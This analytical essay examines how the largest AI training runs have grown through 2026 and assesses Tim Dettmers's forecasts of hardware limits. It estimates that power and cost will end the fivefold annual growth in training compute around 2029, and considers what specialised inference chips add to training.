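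The largest training runs have lately grown more slowly than the fleets. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Compute therefore about doubled in 14 months, while the fivefold annual trend would have brought it to 3.3 × 10²⁷. Other companies may have completed larger runs without disclosing them. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest run of 2026, which would still be well below the trend.

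OpenAI was far from the limit of its hardware, so this slowdown does not show that it had hit the wall Dettmers predicted. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the run was its first on more than 100,000 GPUs. That many GPUs need about 0.27 gigawatts, a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The largest data centre today has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 8-bit precision and 30 per cent utilisation, it could do nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, eight times as much as the Astra run used.

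Developers have chosen to use much of their computing for work other than training larger models. In 2025 OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between serving users and research, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments instead of final training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes that choice partly to market pressure, since a larger run would have taken longer. Increasing size alone has also brought less improvement than hoped. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet was not markedly better than smaller ones.

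Anthropic's models give the clearest evidence of how much software contributes. The company has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, a fifth of Grok 4's total. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) highlights this figure, though a commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. If chips account for a factor of about 1.5, software, smaller models and lower margins account for the remaining factor of 6 to 600.

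AI progress has not slowed down. Dettmers called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive, but Epoch AI measured faster improvement on its combined index of test scores in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This faster improvement does not amount to AGI. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaders of its index.

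Dettmers was right that software can matter more than size. But data centres have not become the liability he predicted, because the companies with the best software are also buying computing fastest, to run experiments and serve customers.

Software may have even more room to improve than hardware. Forethought estimated the room at about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 5 orders more than the 10²⁴ it assigns to a human lifetime of learning, and added 4 to 10 orders for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. That estimate is now out of date, and replacing 10²⁹ with the reported 10²⁷ lowers the midpoint to 10 orders. All such estimates assume that a FLOP in a brain and a FLOP in a GPU are comparable, which is doubtful.

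### The forecast of 2020

Dettmers had already predicted, in the forum discussion *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), that the chip industry would hit five limits "within a couple of years": the size of atoms, heat per unit of area, printing errors, the speed of light and the slowness of large on-chip memories. Posting as tim_dettmers, he allowed for two more orders of magnitude of capability, plus one or two from networks that scale better, such as mixtures of experts.

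His timing was wrong, since none of these limits had stopped progress in AI by 2022 or 2023. He thought poor manufacturing yields made stacked memory barely economic, but it is now standard in AI accelerators. He also expected the speed of light and poor networking to cap the size of clusters, but GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, and OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 online. GPT-3, the leading model when he made his predictions, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Astra took over 3,000 times as much.

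His allowance of three to four orders of magnitude has held up better, if he meant the size of training runs, though he never defined the unit. Training runs have grown by a factor of 3,000, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, so the next few years will test it. But much of that growth came from higher spending, which physics does not limit to four orders of magnitude.

The argument from the speed of light is weak when computers are compared with the brain. Another participant in the thread noted that a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to pass on a signal, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. A computer almost as large as the Moon could therefore match the brain's delays.

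The argument about heat was better, because manufacturers did run into that problem. They got past it by raising the power of a chip from 400 watts to 2,300 and cooling it with liquid, but they can't repeat that increase many times.

### A training run, factor by factor

The size of a training run is the product of four quantities:

FLOP = power × FLOP per joule × time × utilisation

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts would run 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs with a total of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second, which is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic. That is 2.7 kilowatts per GPU and 2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the whole site. OpenAI has not published the utilisation for GPT-6 Astra's training run, but at 30 per cent, 100,000 of these GPUs would need about 70 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

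The middle columns of the table show Epoch's proposed 10-gigawatt, 100-day run, spread over sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre, but with Rubin GPUs and 40 per cent utilisation. A Rubin chip alone does 7.6 × 10¹² 8-bit FLOP per joule, but the figure for the whole site falls to about 3.5 × 10¹² if processors, networks and cooling take the same share of the power as in Epoch's Blackwell design. Epoch's own total, with Blackwell chips and 30 per cent utilisation, is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

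The last columns show the result with every factor at its limit. Ho and colleagues multiplied their CMOS ceiling by the world's energy use in 2021, 5 × 10²⁰ joules, and got about 10³⁵ FLOP a year at 16 bits. Under their rule for precision, the figure at 8 bits is four times as high, or 6 × 10³⁵.

| Factor | GPT-6 Astra | 10-gigawatt run | Multiple of Astra | Energy-only ceiling | Multiple of Astra |
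|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.27 GW | 10 GW | 37 | 16,000 GW | 59,000 |
| 8-bit FLOP per joule, whole site | 2 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹² | 1.8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 600 |
| Time | 70 days | 100 days | 1.4 | 365 days | 5.2 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Total FLOP | 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 120 | 6 × 10³⁵ | 600 million |

Gains from utilisation and training time will run out first. Together they offer at most a factor of 17, which is less than two years of growth at the usual rate. The realistic gain is a factor of 1.9, or about five months of growth. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and expects them to stop contributing around 2027. A developer who trains for a year finishes with a model built on year-old methods, and might have done better to start later with newer chips.

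After that, training compute can grow only through more efficient chips and more power. If efficiency keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, power has to grow 3.7-fold a year to keep training compute growing fivefold a year.

| September | Training run at 5-fold growth | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.27 GW |
| 2027 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 GW |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.8 GW |
| 2029 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 14 GW |
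| 2030 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 52 GW |

Single sites already have the gigawatt needed in 2027, and developers can build another in about two years. Fourteen gigawatts for one run in 2029 would be very hard to assemble, and 52 gigawatts would be over 40 per cent of the world's current data centre capacity. Forethought estimates that sites on the ground cost $37.6 billion per gigawatt over five years, so 14 gigawatts would cost about $530 billion and 52 gigawatts nearly $2 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026, though it judges financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

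The fivefold trend will therefore probably end around 2029, about two years after Dettmers's latest date, because of limits on power and money. Chip efficiency has little effect on the timing. If it stopped improving today, the run would need 14 gigawatts only about seven months earlier.

A shortage of training data could become a problem sooner. The same forum estimate that puts the largest training run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP puts the largest of 2028 at 2 × 10²⁸. That is close to the trend in the table, but the 2028 model would have 4.5 times less training data than a model of its size should have.

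Once power stops growing, further growth in computing depends on chip efficiency. At the present rate of improvement, a developer limited to 10 gigawatts would wait eight years for each tenfold increase in computing, and 22 years to get from Blackwell to the CMOS ceiling. If Dettmers is right that GPUs can barely be improved further, hardware scaling would nearly stop once power stopped growing. Physical limits allow further gains, but the A100's successors have already used the easiest ways of achieving them.

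### What inference chips add to training

Specialised inference chips do little for a training run directly. Training processes huge numbers of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so Jalapeño's advantage in reading memory matters much less, and OpenAI did not design the chip for training. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because the chip must also calculate how to adjust every parameter. It must store intermediate results for that calculation and exchange the adjustments with all the other chips.

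The chips can help indirectly by freeing GPUs for research and training. The Signal reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much inference per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300. Suppose that half of a company's power goes to inference, as at OpenAI in 2025, and that Jalapeño takes over all of it. The same service would need 26 to 33 per cent of the company's power, and the share left for research and training would rise from 50 per cent to between 67 and 74. That increase of a third to a half equals two or three months of growth in training compute, and the company can make the switch only once.

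But some training now consists largely of inference. Dettmers and colleagues released a coding model in January 2026 that learned from 7,000 worked attempts at programming tasks, which an existing model generated in 19 GPU-days. If generating text took half the energy of a training run, chips 1.7 times as efficient at it would cut the run's total energy use by about a fifth. Even a hardwired chip like the Taalas HC1 could produce such examples, as long as the model that generates them stays fixed. Reinforcement learning requires a chip that can load new parameters, because the model learns from its own attempts and its parameters keep changing.
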